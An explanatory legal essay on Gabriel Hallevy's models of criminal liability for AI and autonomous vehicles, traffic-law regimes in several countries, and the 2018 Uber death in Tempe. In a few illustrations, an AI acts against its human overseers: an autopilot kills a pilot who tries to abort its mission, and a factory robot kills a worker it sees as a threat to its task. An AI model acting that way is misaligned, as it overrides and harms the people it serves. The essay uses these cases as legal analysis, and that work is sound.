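# Gabriel Hallevy on criminal liability for unmanned and autonomous vehicles

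## What did Hallevy argue about unmanned vehicles?

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law at Ono Academic College, has argued since 2010 that existing criminal law can deal with offences involving artificial intelligence, whether a person commits them using an AI system or the system itself commits them. He applied this argument to unmanned vehicles in an article for a special edition of the Australian *Journal of Law, Information and Science*. Unmanned vehicles are land, air or sea vehicles that have no human driver or pilot on board and are steered remotely or by software.

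Hallevy's subject is criminal guilt. A criminal court decides whether someone committed an offence, and the state may then punish the offender, whereas a civil court can make an owner, manufacturer or insurer compensate the person injured in a crash. With an ordinary car, the suspect is nearly always the driver. Where AI is involved, Hallevy (2015), in *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, names the programmer, the manufacturer, the user and "perhaps" the AI system itself as possible suspects.

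### Two elements and nothing more

Hallevy (2010), in the article *I, Robot*, begins with the usual structure of an offence, which has an external element and a mental element. The external element, or actus reus, includes conduct, meaning an act or a failure to act where the law imposes a duty. For some offences it also includes circumstances or a result. In drink-driving, the conduct is driving and the circumstance is the alcohol in the driver's blood. Causing death by dangerous driving requires a result, the death. The mental element, or mens rea, is the state of mind that the offence requires.

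Hallevy grades the mental element. At the top stands knowledge, to which some offences add intent. A driver who sees a cyclist and steers into him in order to kill him has both. Negligence ranks lower: the offender did not know, but a reasonable person would have known. A driver who reads a text message and so misses a red light is negligent. The lowest grade belongs to strict liability offences, for which the prosecution need not prove intent, knowledge or negligence. Speeding is one in many countries, so a driver with a faulty speedometer is guilty all the same. (The driving examples are illustrations and not Hallevy's own.)

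Hallevy argues that an entity that meets the external and mental elements of an offence is liable for it, and that the law requires "no other criteria or capabilities", whether the entity is a human, a corporation or a robot. A spider can act, he writes, but as far as scientists know it cannot form a mental element, so its bite is no crime. A parrot that repeats a libel is innocent for the same reason. On this view, these animals escape liability because the mental element is missing, not merely because they are animals. Hallevy reads the history of corporations in the same way. The law treated them as incapable of crime for centuries, until an English court imposed criminal liability on one in 1635. Lawyers then found ways to attribute acts and states of mind to an entity that has no soul.

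A critic can dispute that a machine can meet the external and mental elements, or that meeting them is enough for criminal liability. Hallevy thinks the external element is easy to meet, since a machine that moves its own parts performs acts, but he concedes that the mental element is "the real legal challenge". The claim that the two elements are enough faces a difficulty within criminal law, which exempts young children and the mentally ill even where both elements seem to be present. Hallevy treats these exemptions as special defences with their own reasons, which he thinks mostly do not apply to a properly working machine.

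### The vehicle article and its setting

Hallevy's article is titled "Unmanned Vehicles – Subordination to Criminal Law under the Modern Concept of Criminal Liability". He often uses the word "subordination". Elsewhere it refers to the process by which corporations came under criminal law, and the title applies the same idea to vehicles. The outline of his argument here is reconstructed from his companion papers and books.

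The special edition, on the law of unmanned vehicles, grew out of an earlier survey in the same journal. That survey, *The Laws of Man over Vehicles Unmanned* (Gogarty and Hagger, 2008), covers the legal response to robotic vehicles at sea, on land and in the air in more than seventy pages. *Unmanned Vehicles, Surveillance Saturation and Prisons of the Mind*, Gogarty's comment for the special edition, treats the survey as the edition's "précis", the common starting text for the discussion. Citations of Hallevy's article give different years and page numbers. The issue is dated 2011/2012, and at least some of its pieces had two sets of page numbers, one of their own and one running through the volume, which probably explains most of the differences.

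Gogarty, another contributor to the journal, calls unmanned vehicles "problem magnifiers" for the law because they are designed to extend a controller's reach into places the law did not previously need to cover. He finds existing law too weak to limit drone surveillance and wants a public debate about new rules. Davis (2011) discusses civilian vehicles under the common law in *The (common) law of man over (civilian) vehicles unmanned*. Outside the journal, *Legal Issues for UVS*, a book chapter on unmanned vehicle systems, places their use in a "regulatory gap".

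Hallevy's position is compatible with this, although it seems to contradict it, because the two claims concern different things. A country may have no rules about where a drone may fly or what a driverless car must do before it goes on the road, and still have a usable law of homicide. His argument is about guilt once an offence exists, and it doesn't help in deciding which uses of unmanned vehicles ought to be offences.

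### Three models of liability

If only the two elements matter, a court still has to determine who met them when a machine did part of the work. Hallevy offers three models for this, listed below under the names used in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010).

In the *perpetration-via-another model*, the machine is an innocent agent, meaning that it carries out an offence for someone else without being criminally responsible. The law has long treated a small child this way when an adult gets the child to carry out an offence. The programmer or user supplies the criminal intent, and the law treats the machine's act as that person's own.

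The *natural-probable-consequence model* applies to a programmer or user who did not plan the offence but should have foreseen it. Hallevy's example is an autopilot that kills the human pilot for trying to abort the mission. Courts developed the rule for accomplices, to determine the others' liability when one of them goes beyond the agreed crime, and Hallevy extends it to programmers and users.

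Under the *direct liability model*, the AI system is itself the offender because it meets both elements of the offence. It can be guilty even if no human behind it is.

Hallevy allows a court to apply more than one of these models together. He writes that liability is "not to be divided, but rather, added". If a programmer should have foreseen a killing and the system was only an innocent agent, the programmer alone is liable for the death. If the system also met the elements of the offence, both are liable, and neither is excused by the other's liability. He also considers an AI system that programs another AI system to commit a crime. The first would be directly liable, and the second would be its innocent agent.

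Hallevy expects the combination to make criminal liability far harder to evade. How much harder depends heavily on the direct liability model. Without it, if no human intended a death and no reasonable programmer or user would have foreseen it, nobody can be convicted of an offence that requires at least negligence. Some lawyers would call that a gap in the law, while others would call the death simply an accident.

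### Who controls the vehicle

"Unmanned" vehicles differ greatly in who drives them. A remotely piloted drone has a human pilot at a distance. If she deliberately flies it into a crowd, her position is close to that of the burglar in Hallevy's comparison, who forces a window with a screwdriver and is responsible for the tool's "action". Her distance from the drone doesn't change the analysis, and a prosecutor hardly needs a theory of artificial intelligence.

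Cars are harder to classify. *Autonomous Vehicles*, Ken-Dror Feldman's research project on criminal liability, starts from the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed in 2014. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2 the car handles both, but a human must keep watching the road. At level 3 the human may stop watching but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no human driver within set limits, such as one city or fair weather, and a level 5 car would need none anywhere.

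The automation levels came after Hallevy's vehicle article, so matching them to his models is an illustration, not his own work. Up to level 2, a person must supervise the car, and the natural question after a crash is whether that person was negligent. At level 3, the person and the car share the job, so liability depends largely on whether the car alerted the person in time. At levels 4 and 5, the person inside is a passenger. The likely suspects are then the people who built and programmed the car, under the natural-probable-consequence model, and the direct liability model begins to seem less far-fetched.

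The level of automation does not settle liability, though. Someone who programs a level 5 car to run down an enemy is as guilty as someone who does it at the wheel, since both control the car. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter on the criminal responsibility of those who program autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, raises this issue of control in its title. A stranger can also take control. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, an article published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, drew on Hallevy's models and listed the possible offenders as the user, the software company, the manufacturer, the car, and a hacker. Hallevy's own list does not include the hacker, but his theory covers this case. Someone who hacks a car in order to kill with it uses the car as an innocent agent, whatever its level of automation.

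Hallevy says that the perpetration-via-another model does not fit an AI system that decides to commit an offence based on its own accumulated experience or knowledge. For a vehicle, a court would therefore have to ask both who was in charge and where the particular decision came from. The second question may be much harder to answer, because it requires evidence about the software as well as the people.

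### From the 2010 articles to the 2019 paper

Over the next decade, Hallevy applied nearly the same models to a wider range of cases. One of the two 2010 articles, which later appeared in Turkish as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018), opens with a death in a Japanese motorcycle factory in 1981. According to Hallevy, a robot wrongly identified a worker as a threat to its task, calculated that the most efficient solution was to push him into a neighbouring machine, and resumed work after doing so. Industrial robots of that period mostly repeated fixed movements, so this account probably greatly overstates the robot's ability to reason.

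Hallevy's *When Robots Kill* (2013), written for a wider public, covers only physical robots and homicide. In a review, Charney agrees that Hallevy was the first to set out how the existing framework could apply to AI, but she objects that he never states the minimum capabilities a machine needs. He reserves liability for "strong AI" and leaves readers to work out what that means. She also considers the AI of the time too primitive for the awareness and volition his account requires. According to her summary, Hallevy requires an offender *capable* of awareness even for negligence and strict liability offences, so on his theory a car without that capacity could not itself be guilty even of speeding.

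The 2015 book drops its predecessor's restrictions to cover every type of advanced AI system and every type of offence, and it adds the liability of accomplices. Its structure follows the theory closely, taking general intent, negligence and strict liability in turn and examining for each the direct liability of the machine, the indirect liability of humans, and the two combined. The cover text lists unmanned vehicles first among the systems already in common use. *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (Hallevy, 2019) restates the same three models and still presents them as available "within the current definitions of criminal law".

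By 2015 Hallevy had become more guarded about criminal liability for machines. In 2010 he had written that it would be "outrageous" not to bring robots under human law, as corporations had been. In the preface to his 2015 book, he allows that perhaps machines should not be criminally liable, "at least yet". But he argues that their liability is inevitable if the basic definitions of criminal law stay as they are, and he calls this consequence "odd and weird".

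On this reading, Hallevy argues only that if the current definitions of offences stay in place, machines that meet them cannot be exempted. Someone who finds a guilty car absurd can accept every step of the argument and conclude that legislatures should change the definitions, for example by providing that only humans and corporations can commit offences. Even the conditional claim depends on whether Hallevy interprets the current definitions correctly. Many criminal statutes apply to "a person", and a court that took the word to mean a human being or a corporation could acquit the car without any reform.

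## Who answers when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule?

Suppose a driverless car does 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Nobody gets hurt, and a roadside camera records the speed. In many countries speeding is a strict liability offence, so if a human had been driving, the prosecution would only have to show who drove, where and how fast. It would not have to prove the driver's state of mind.

This makes speeding the easiest case for Hallevy's theory, because the prosecution doesn't have to prove the mental element, which is the hard part of convicting a machine. It has to prove only the external element, which consists of the conduct (driving) and the circumstance (a speed above the limit for that road). If software controlled the accelerator, then the software drove the car, at least in the everyday sense of the word.

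Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, applies Hallevy's models to an example of his own, a self-driving car that breaks the speed limit. He thinks a court could quite possibly hold the driving program itself guilty of speeding.

Kingston's conclusion is less secure than it looks, because he also notes that a child or an animal remains an innocent agent even for strict liability offences. The offender's mind therefore still matters somewhat, even when the offence has no mental element. For example, a five-year-old who releases a handbrake is not guilty of a traffic offence. To convict the driving program, a court would have to decide that it resembles an adult driver more than the child, and the camera's reading would not help the court decide that.

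As Charney reads him, Hallevy would not hold a car criminally liable if it is incapable of awareness. Kingston sets a lower threshold, counting as AI any computer system that recognises a situation and then recommends or takes an action. His definition would cover the system in a car he hired, which cut the engine when he reversed too close to a hedge, but few people would want to prosecute that car.

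Hallevy's other two models can also apply to the speeding car, depending on why it was speeding. To illustrate, if the owner altered the software so that the car would ignore speed limits, the owner committed the offence and the car was an innocent agent. If the developer carelessly left an old limit in the car's map, the developer could be liable under the natural-probable-consequence model. Kingston thinks this model can apply to negligence and strict liability offences even when the program had an innocent purpose, though perhaps not to offences that require knowledge.

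But suppose road workers put up a temporary sign that morning and a parked lorry hid it from the car's cameras. A court could well convict a human driver who missed it for the same reason. If there is no human driver and the developer was not careless, the court can convict either the program or nobody.

### Who is the driver?

Strict liability lets a court ignore the defendant's state of mind, but the court still needs a defendant. Traffic statutes usually hold the driver responsible, and their drafters assumed the driver would be human.

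Oh (2020), in *The Road to Realising Modern Vehicular Responsibility*, studies this problem in New Zealand. She considers only cars that need no human driver anywhere, so everyone on board is a passenger. New Zealand's Land Transport Act 1998 hardly defines "driver", beyond including people who ride motorcycles, mopeds and bicycles. Some of its offences use broader words. Reckless driving covers anyone who "operates" a vehicle, which can mean using it on a road, or causing or permitting it to be there, even from a distance. Dangerous driving covers a person who "causes a motor vehicle to be driven". Someone who orders a driverless taxi arguably both operates it and causes it to be driven.

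Oddly, the wording may also leave a passenger more exposed to liability when nobody is hurt, because the offence of reckless driving that injures someone uses the narrower phrase about driving or causing a vehicle to be driven. Michael Cameron, a legal researcher whose work Oh draws on, calls the allocation of terms "something of a lottery".

Passengers are probably at less risk of conviction for the offences Oh discusses than the wording suggests, because a court would surely hesitate to call someone reckless for sitting in the back seat. A strict liability offence in the same broad terms would be worse for passengers, who could not avoid liability by showing that they did nothing wrong.

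Oh wants Parliament to protect passengers without leaving everyone free of liability. She quotes Cameron's objection that such a gap "is essentially a decision to legalise that action". She would make manufacturers criminally liable when their gross negligence causes serious harm or the risk of it. She argues that a company fears the loss of reputation after a conviction more than a regulator's penalty. But a single outdated entry in a speed map would rarely amount to gross negligence, so the car doing 70 would usually lead to no conviction under her proposal.

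A legislature could instead change who counts as a person, as Tennessee did in 2017 when it extended "person" in its motor vehicle code to include an engaged automated driving system. But Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, report that the wider definition doesn't seem to apply to civil or criminal liability. The speeding program would therefore apparently not be a defendant in Tennessee either.

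### The British scheme

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with the problem in much more detail. It lets a government minister authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Driving "legally" here means driving with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so Parliament expected authorised cars to break the rules sometimes.

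For some cars the Act requires a "user-in-charge", a person who sits in a position to take control but is not driving. This person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives itself, so if it does 70 in a 50 zone, they are not guilty of speeding. The immunity also covers the moment after a handover. Someone who takes the wheel while the car is doing 70 is technically speeding at once, but remains protected unless their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

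The UK Parliament attached several exceptions to the user-in-charge's immunity. The car may issue a "transition demand", a signal that the person must take over within a set period. The immunity ends when that period does, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a person who hasn't responded. The immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or bad parking if the user chooses to leave the car. It doesn't protect a user who deliberately interferes with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it isn't authorised to. The user-in-charge still counts as the driver for other purposes, so the rules on a driver's condition and qualifications still apply. A person who claims immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not run out.

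Other cars will need no user-in-charge, and the people inside them are passengers. A licensed operator must oversee these journeys and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. It is an offence to use a car with nobody in a position to control it, or to cause or permit someone else to do so, unless the car has the right authorisation and a licensed operator oversees the trip. The offence is worded about as broadly as New Zealand's, but the Act gives a defence to people who did not know the facts and could not reasonably have known them, which should protect the ordinary taxi passenger.

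Every authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which must keep the car up to the standard for authorisation. This company is legally responsible for the speeding, but not criminally liable. Under the Act, a vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence if done by a person in control of it, even if nothing could be proved about that person's mental state. Speeding meets this definition, but an offence that requires proof of intent does not.

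After an infraction, the minister can order the company to prevent similar ones or to compensate road users, or can impose a financial penalty. The minister can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. None of these steps requires proof that the company was at fault. The company avoids the orders and the penalty if the infraction was entirely due to the licensed operator's failure to meet its own obligations.

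A company still commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading information that bears on how safely its vehicles are likely to travel, or if it fails to provide such information when required. Suppose a developer's tests showed that its software missed temporary speed signs, and the developer left those results out of a required report. It could be convicted without proof that it meant to deceive anyone, unless it proved that it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

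The offence carries up to five years in prison for an individual. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The employee the company nominated as responsible for the information is also guilty, unless they took every reasonable precaution. A senior manager who consented to or connived in the offence is guilty too.

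### What is in force in Britain

Most of this scheme had still not taken effect in the second half of 2026. The official text of the Act, up to date to 12 June, lists the company's duties and the immunity of the user-in-charge as not yet in force. In late July, the law firm Simmons & Simmons reported in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) that much of the wider framework still depended on secondary legislation.

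Nobody can rely on the immunity until there are authorised cars, and the minister cannot authorise any until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles and it has taken effect. The statement was still a draft on 10 September, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government has delayed full operation of the Act until late 2027.

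Some parts of the Automated Vehicles Act are already in force. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and its software since 1 January 2026. A stranger who rewrites a car's software to make it speed could therefore already face a tampering charge. Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May, but Digital Policy Alert reports that the section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules did not take effect at the same time.

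In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that companies were testing driverless vehicles in the city and hoped to launch passenger services before the end of the year. The national government grants the permits, but Transport for London has to consent.

From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a vehicle to British users unless it is officially recognised as able to drive itself. This rule matters for liability because a driver who mistakes a driver-assistance system for a self-driving one gets no immunity.

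### France and Singapore

France acted earlier than Britain, with an ordinance in April 2021. In *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, Giannini and Kwik (2023) compare this ordinance with two Singaporean proposals and with the 2022 report by Britain's Law Commissions that led to the British Act. They cite Hallevy's vehicle article but focus mainly on "negligence failures", their term for cases in which AI causes harm and the usual tests of foresight and risk-taking fail to identify a responsible human.

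Under the French rules, the driver is not liable for violations that occur while an automated system controls the car, if the driver has used the system under its approved conditions. The driver must stay able to respond to a request to take over, and becomes liable again once the time allowed for taking over has passed. The manufacturer is criminally liable if the car unintentionally kills or injures someone while the system is in control, but only if the prosecution proves fault. That provision doesn't cover a car that speeds without hurting anyone. As Giannini and Kwik describe them, the French rules excuse the driver in that case but don't make the manufacturer liable instead.

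The French code also requires the system itself to notify the driver when it can take control, alert the driver when it no longer can, and bring the car to a low-risk state if the driver doesn't respond. For Hallevy, failing to act where the law imposes a duty can satisfy the external element of an offense, so a system that failed to perform these tasks could meet that element under his direct liability model. Giannini and Kwik instead argue that, unless the law holds the AI system directly liable, these duties fall indirectly on its makers, who must build a car that can carry them out.

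One commentator they cite thinks the French immunity does little more than restate the ordinary rules on negligence. This supports Hallevy's view that existing law can cope, but it seems less convincing for speeding. Reasonable reliance on the system is a good defence to a charge of negligence, but it may be no defence to a strict liability charge, where an express immunity makes a real difference.

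In 2018, a committee reviewing Singapore's Penal Code suggested two offences that would cover AI in general. One would punish people who rashly, negligently or knowingly make, alter or use a computer program in a way that creates a risk to life or safety, even if no harm follows. The other would punish someone with a program in their care who knowingly fails to take reasonable steps against likely injury, danger or "annoyance to the public". Giannini and Kwik find the second offence far too broad and ask whether every AI system that learns is "likely" to cause harm. Either offence could conceivably apply when a driverless car speeds, before it hits anyone. The maximum penalty would be a year in prison, a fine of 5,000 dollars, or both.

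In 2021, a committee of the Singapore Academy of Law considered making AI systems legal persons so that courts could convict them, but decided against it. It suggested borrowing from workplace safety law, under which employers must take reasonably practicable measures to prevent harm. A similar duty would fall on whoever was close enough to the AI system and had the resources to change what it did.

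The three approaches differ over how much a person in the car must notice without being told. If a police officer signals the car to stop after an accident, the Singaporean approach would allow a law that requires the user to step in, even if the car has not issued a transition demand. Under the British approach, the car must stop or issue a transition demand. The French approach falls between the two, since the driver must respond to certain events, such as an approaching emergency vehicle. The British Law Commissions also rejected the French condition about terms of use, because they thought it unrealistic to expect people to check long lists before switching a system on.

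Giannini and Kwik worry that a handover rule can make the driver a scapegoat. If the takeover period is too short for a person to understand the situation, the immunity gives the driver very little protection. They want experiments to determine how long people need, and compulsory training and a licence for users. The training would also stop users from pleading ignorance of how the system works. These recommendations seem sensible for cars that hand back control, but they don't help robotaxi passengers, who have no controls to take over.

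### A proposal for the European Union

The EU has detailed technical rules for automated vehicles, but in 2023 Gless and Ligeti found no matching rules on criminal liability. They propose basing this liability on duties that were already in EU law or in preparation at the time. Manufacturers must test a system before selling it, monitor it afterwards and react to reports of malfunctions, if necessary by taking the car off the market. Human drivers must stay alert enough to respond to the system's prompts. A manufacturer or driver who neglected these duties could be prosecuted if someone were hurt, while a manufacturer who met the strict EU standards could be treated as having taken due care.

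The EU has limited power to make criminal law. Gless and Ligeti rely on Article 83(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows minimum rules on offences when those rules are essential to implementing an EU policy effectively in a harmonised area. One could object that the EU should first see whether administrative penalties and civil liability are enough. Gless and Ligeti reply that some of the possible harm is too grave to wait. This is reasonable for deaths and serious injuries, but it hardly justifies EU criminal law for a car that was 20 km/h over the speed limit.

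### Guilt or a regulatory duty

Of Hallevy's models, perpetration-via-another most clearly matches these rules. Under the British Act, users who tamper with a car to make it drive itself outside its authorised conditions lose their immunity, and a stranger who interferes with the software can be guilty of tampering. In both cases, the person who misused the machine can be criminally liable, much as Hallevy says they should be.

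The French rule on manufacturers, Singapore's proposed offence of negligently creating a risk, and Gless and Ligeti's plan are all close to Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model. Under each, someone who did not plan the harm answers for failing to prevent it. But the three rest on duties that apply directly to makers and users, while Hallevy extends a rule about accomplices.

None of these rules makes the driving program a criminal, as the direct liability model would. The British idea of a vehicle that "commits a traffic infraction" comes closest. An official considers what the car did without considering any state of mind, which is roughly how Kingston would convict the program of speeding. But the result is an order or a penalty for a company, and nobody is convicted. The British approach keeps the convenience of strict liability but moves the burden from a driver in court to a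 company dealing with a regulator.

It also departs from Hallevy's principle of adding liabilities together. Parliament divided them by excusing the user-in-charge for the car's driving and excusing the company when the operator alone caused the infraction. A Hallevy supporter could fairly answer that he described what criminal law makes possible, and that a legislature can choose otherwise.

Replacing guilt with regulation seems to do little harm when the offense is speeding. An ordinary speeding conviction carries little stigma, and a regulator who can order changes to the software may prevent more speeding than a court that fines one driver at a time. The replacement is much harder to justify when the car has killed someone.

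## Who is guilty when an autonomous vehicle kills someone?

Criminal law grades killings largely by the killer's state of mind. Someone who meant to kill is usually guilty of murder, someone who carelessly caused a death may be guilty of a lesser offence such as negligent homicide, and someone who could not have foreseen the death has usually committed no crime. When a death involves an autonomous vehicle, a court therefore has to establish what the programmer, the user and anyone else involved intended or should have foreseen.

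### A killing that someone planned

A programmer who wants a colleague dead writes code that makes a delivery drone fly into him on his way to work. She is asleep when it hits him. Part of the offence seems to be missing, because she never struck anyone, and the drone that did had no intent. (This example and the later ones about cars and vans are illustrations, except where the text names an author.)

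Under Hallevy's perpetration-via-another model, the court treats the drone as an innocent agent and its flight as the programmer's own act. She already had the intent when she wrote the code, so it doesn't matter that she was asleep when the drone struck. The act and the intent together make her guilty of murder. Hallevy gives the similar example of a programmer who designs a robot to burn down a factory at night, when nobody is there.

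A user who writes no code can be guilty in the same way. Hallevy imagines an obedient servant robot whose owner orders it to attack anyone who enters the house. He compares this to setting a dog on a trespasser. Likewise, someone who orders a car to run down a neighbour is guilty of the killing, even if the order is a single spoken sentence. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, in Bar News, explains that Australian common law has the same doctrine of innocent agency.

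Hallevy limits this model to AI systems that lack advanced capabilities or whose advanced capabilities the offender doesn't use. It easily covers a drone that flies to fixed coordinates, but may not cover one that recognises the victim's face, predicts his route and chooses when to strike. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) set no such limit in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, writing that a programmer who knowingly makes a robot cause harm uses it as a tool "irrespective of its artificial intelligence". This seems the better rule, since a murderer should not gain a defence by using a more advanced drone.

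### A killing that nobody planned

In Hallevy's autopilot example, the software of a military aircraft is programmed to protect the mission. The pilot switches it on, sees a storm ahead and tries to return to base. The software treats his action as a threat to the mission and acts to remove it, perhaps by cutting off his air supply or firing the ejector seat, and he dies.

The programmer did not want to kill anyone, so the perpetration-via-another model does not apply. Under the natural-probable-consequence model, she is liable if a reasonable programmer would have known that writing the software that way was likely to cause such a death.

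The model has two branches. In the first, the human planned no crime but was careless. Hallevy puts the autopilot's programmer here if she negligently let the software carry out its mission with no restriction to protect human life. She is guilty of negligent homicide if her country has that offence, and of nothing more serious. A car developer would be in the same position if he programmed the software to ignore small objects because test cars kept braking for plastic bags, and a car then ran over a toddler. Users can be negligent too, as when a fleet manager keeps sending out a car that has twice failed to brake for pedestrians.

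In the second branch, the human planned a different crime. Hallevy's example is a programmer who makes a robot rob a bank but doesn't program it to kill, and the robot kills someone who resists. The programmer is guilty of both the robbery and the killing, which counts as manslaughter or murder even though she didn't intend it. Hallevy reasons that people who set out to commit a crime are more dangerous than people who are merely careless. With a vehicle, a thief might program a driverless van to ram a jeweller's window at night, and the van drives into a guard who runs out to stop it.

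The first branch adds little to ordinary law, which already punishes people who negligently cause a death. The second goes much further, because it lets a court convict someone of an intentional crime who lacked the intent. Hallevy justifies this by pointing out that courts already treat accomplices this way. But when a court convicts a getaway driver because another bank robber shot a guard, the driver shares the crime of a guilty killer, whereas the van is not guilty of anything unless a court also accepts the direct liability model. In much of the United States, prosecutors could avoid the problem by charging the thief under the felony murder rule, which covers deaths caused in the course of certain serious crimes.

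### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car, a Volvo with Uber's own driving system, was driving itself while Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel.

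The car was travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h) when its sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. The software could not make the car do this because Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour. Uber had also not designed the system to alert the safety driver.

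Marchant (2020), a legal scholar, writes that six seconds was enough time to stop. He also thinks an ordinary driver would probably not have seen Herzberg in time on the unlit road. The Tempe police disagreed and called the crash "entirely avoidable". According to their records, a television programme was streaming to Vasquez's phone, and she had looked down for nearly a third of the last 22 minutes. She looked up about half a second before the impact. Vasquez told investigators she had been checking the system's messages on the centre console.

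Nobody intended this death or was planning another crime, so only the negligence branch of Hallevy's models for human offenders could apply. The possible defendants were Vasquez, Uber, and the people at Uber who designed the system and ran the tests.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, reported in November 2019 that the main cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, according to the car news site Motor Authority. The board also found failings at Uber, including poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of safety drivers. The software did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

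In March 2019, eight months before the safety board published its full findings about Uber, the Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The local county attorney's office had passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because it had once worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving.

The case against Vasquez went back to the local prosecutors, and a grand jury indicted her in August 2020. The charge was negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become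 a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Endangerment means putting someone at risk, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone died, so no court has convicted anyone of causing Herzberg's death.

In *Killerautos?*, the HIIG article that listed the possible offenders after this crash, Ken-Dror Feldman (2019) applies Hallevy's models according to the car's level of automation. She considers whether punishing each possible defendant would serve purposes such as deterrence and rehabilitation. At levels 3 and 4, she treats the person in the driver's seat as a driver, who is liable under current law but can show that they were not negligent or had too little time to act. Prosecutors can also charge the manufacturer or software company if it contributed to the offence.

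At level 5, Ken-Dror Feldman would not punish the passenger, who may be a child or drunk and has no control over the car. Punishing the passenger would not teach anyone to drive differently. She would look to the manufacturer and the software company, or to an owner who altered the software or failed to install an update. If a hacker caused the crash, she would prosecute the hacker. She might also prosecute the software company under the natural-probable-consequence model if its security was out of date.

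On this approach, the charge against Vasquez was proper, but it did not rule out charging Uber. Ken-Dror Feldman doesn't examine the evidence against either of them. Her treatment of level 4 is also hard to accept now, because she assumes an alert driver will be on board until level 5 arrives, which is not true of level 4 taxis.

### Could a programmer have foreseen it?

A finding of negligence depends heavily on how broadly the court describes the foreseeable risk. Nobody at Uber could have known that Elaine Herzberg would cross that road at about ten o'clock that night, but negligence doesn't require such exact foresight. If it were enough to foresee that a test car might one day kill someone, however, every developer would risk conviction after every death.

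Marta Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, proposes two conditions for holding a programmer responsible. The programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and the risk must fall within her "functional obligations", meaning the part of the work for which she was responsible. Bo uses these conditions to sort the ways in which a self-driving car can go wrong:

- If the car fails to recognise an object because of poor algorithm design, the programmer may be criminally responsible.
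- If someone else labelled the training data wrongly, the programmer arguably could not have foreseen the mistake.
- If the software learned the behaviour from raw data, the court must ask whether the programmer could have foreseen that particular risk or whether it came from an unpredictable encounter on the road.
- If a hacker interfered, the programmer's responsibility depends on whether she could have foreseen the attack and should have guarded against it.
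- If a pedestrian unforeseeably slips and falls in front of a car that is following the rules, the fall breaks the causal link to the programmer.

In Tempe, the software's changing labels look like a design problem. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, so a reasonable programmer would surely have expected the car to meet someone doing so. Disabling the braking was a deliberate choice with an obvious danger, but a manager may have made it, not the person who wrote the code. The missing alert is different because Bo thinks designing the interface between car and driver falls outside a programmer's obligations. She acknowledges that "programmer" is a simplification for a large group of people. Each of them may have made only a small mistake, and each can plausibly blame someone else.

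Prosecuting the company avoids some of this difficulty. In the United States, a corporation can be guilty of offences that its employees commit for its benefit within the scope of their authority, though Gless and colleagues note that some states require a senior manager to have been involved.

Uber could reply that it relied on Vasquez to brake, and that her inattention broke the causal link between its decisions and the death. But Bo describes "automation bias", the tendency of people who supervise a machine to trust it too much and stop paying attention. This tendency makes an inattentive safety driver fairly predictable. Uber had also reduced its test crews from two employees to one, and some staff reportedly warned managers that a lone driver would struggle to stay alert.

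This evidence seems strong enough for a serious case against the company, but not to guarantee a conviction. Criminal negligence in American law generally requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and Uber had at least employed someone to watch the road. The British offences over safety information avoid part of this problem because prosecutors can rely on what the company failed to report.

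### Risks that society accepts

Gless and colleagues consider two extreme answers to the problem of foresight. One is that makers and users are never liable, because a learning car acts on its own. The other is that they are always liable, because everyone knows a learning car may do something unexpected.

They reject the first answer with a comparison to a zoo manager who releases a tiger. He cannot excuse himself by saying that tigers are unpredictable, since that is why he should have kept the cage shut. They also reject the idea that the car's decision breaks the causal link between its maker and the death, because nobody would then be responsible as long as the law cannot punish the car.

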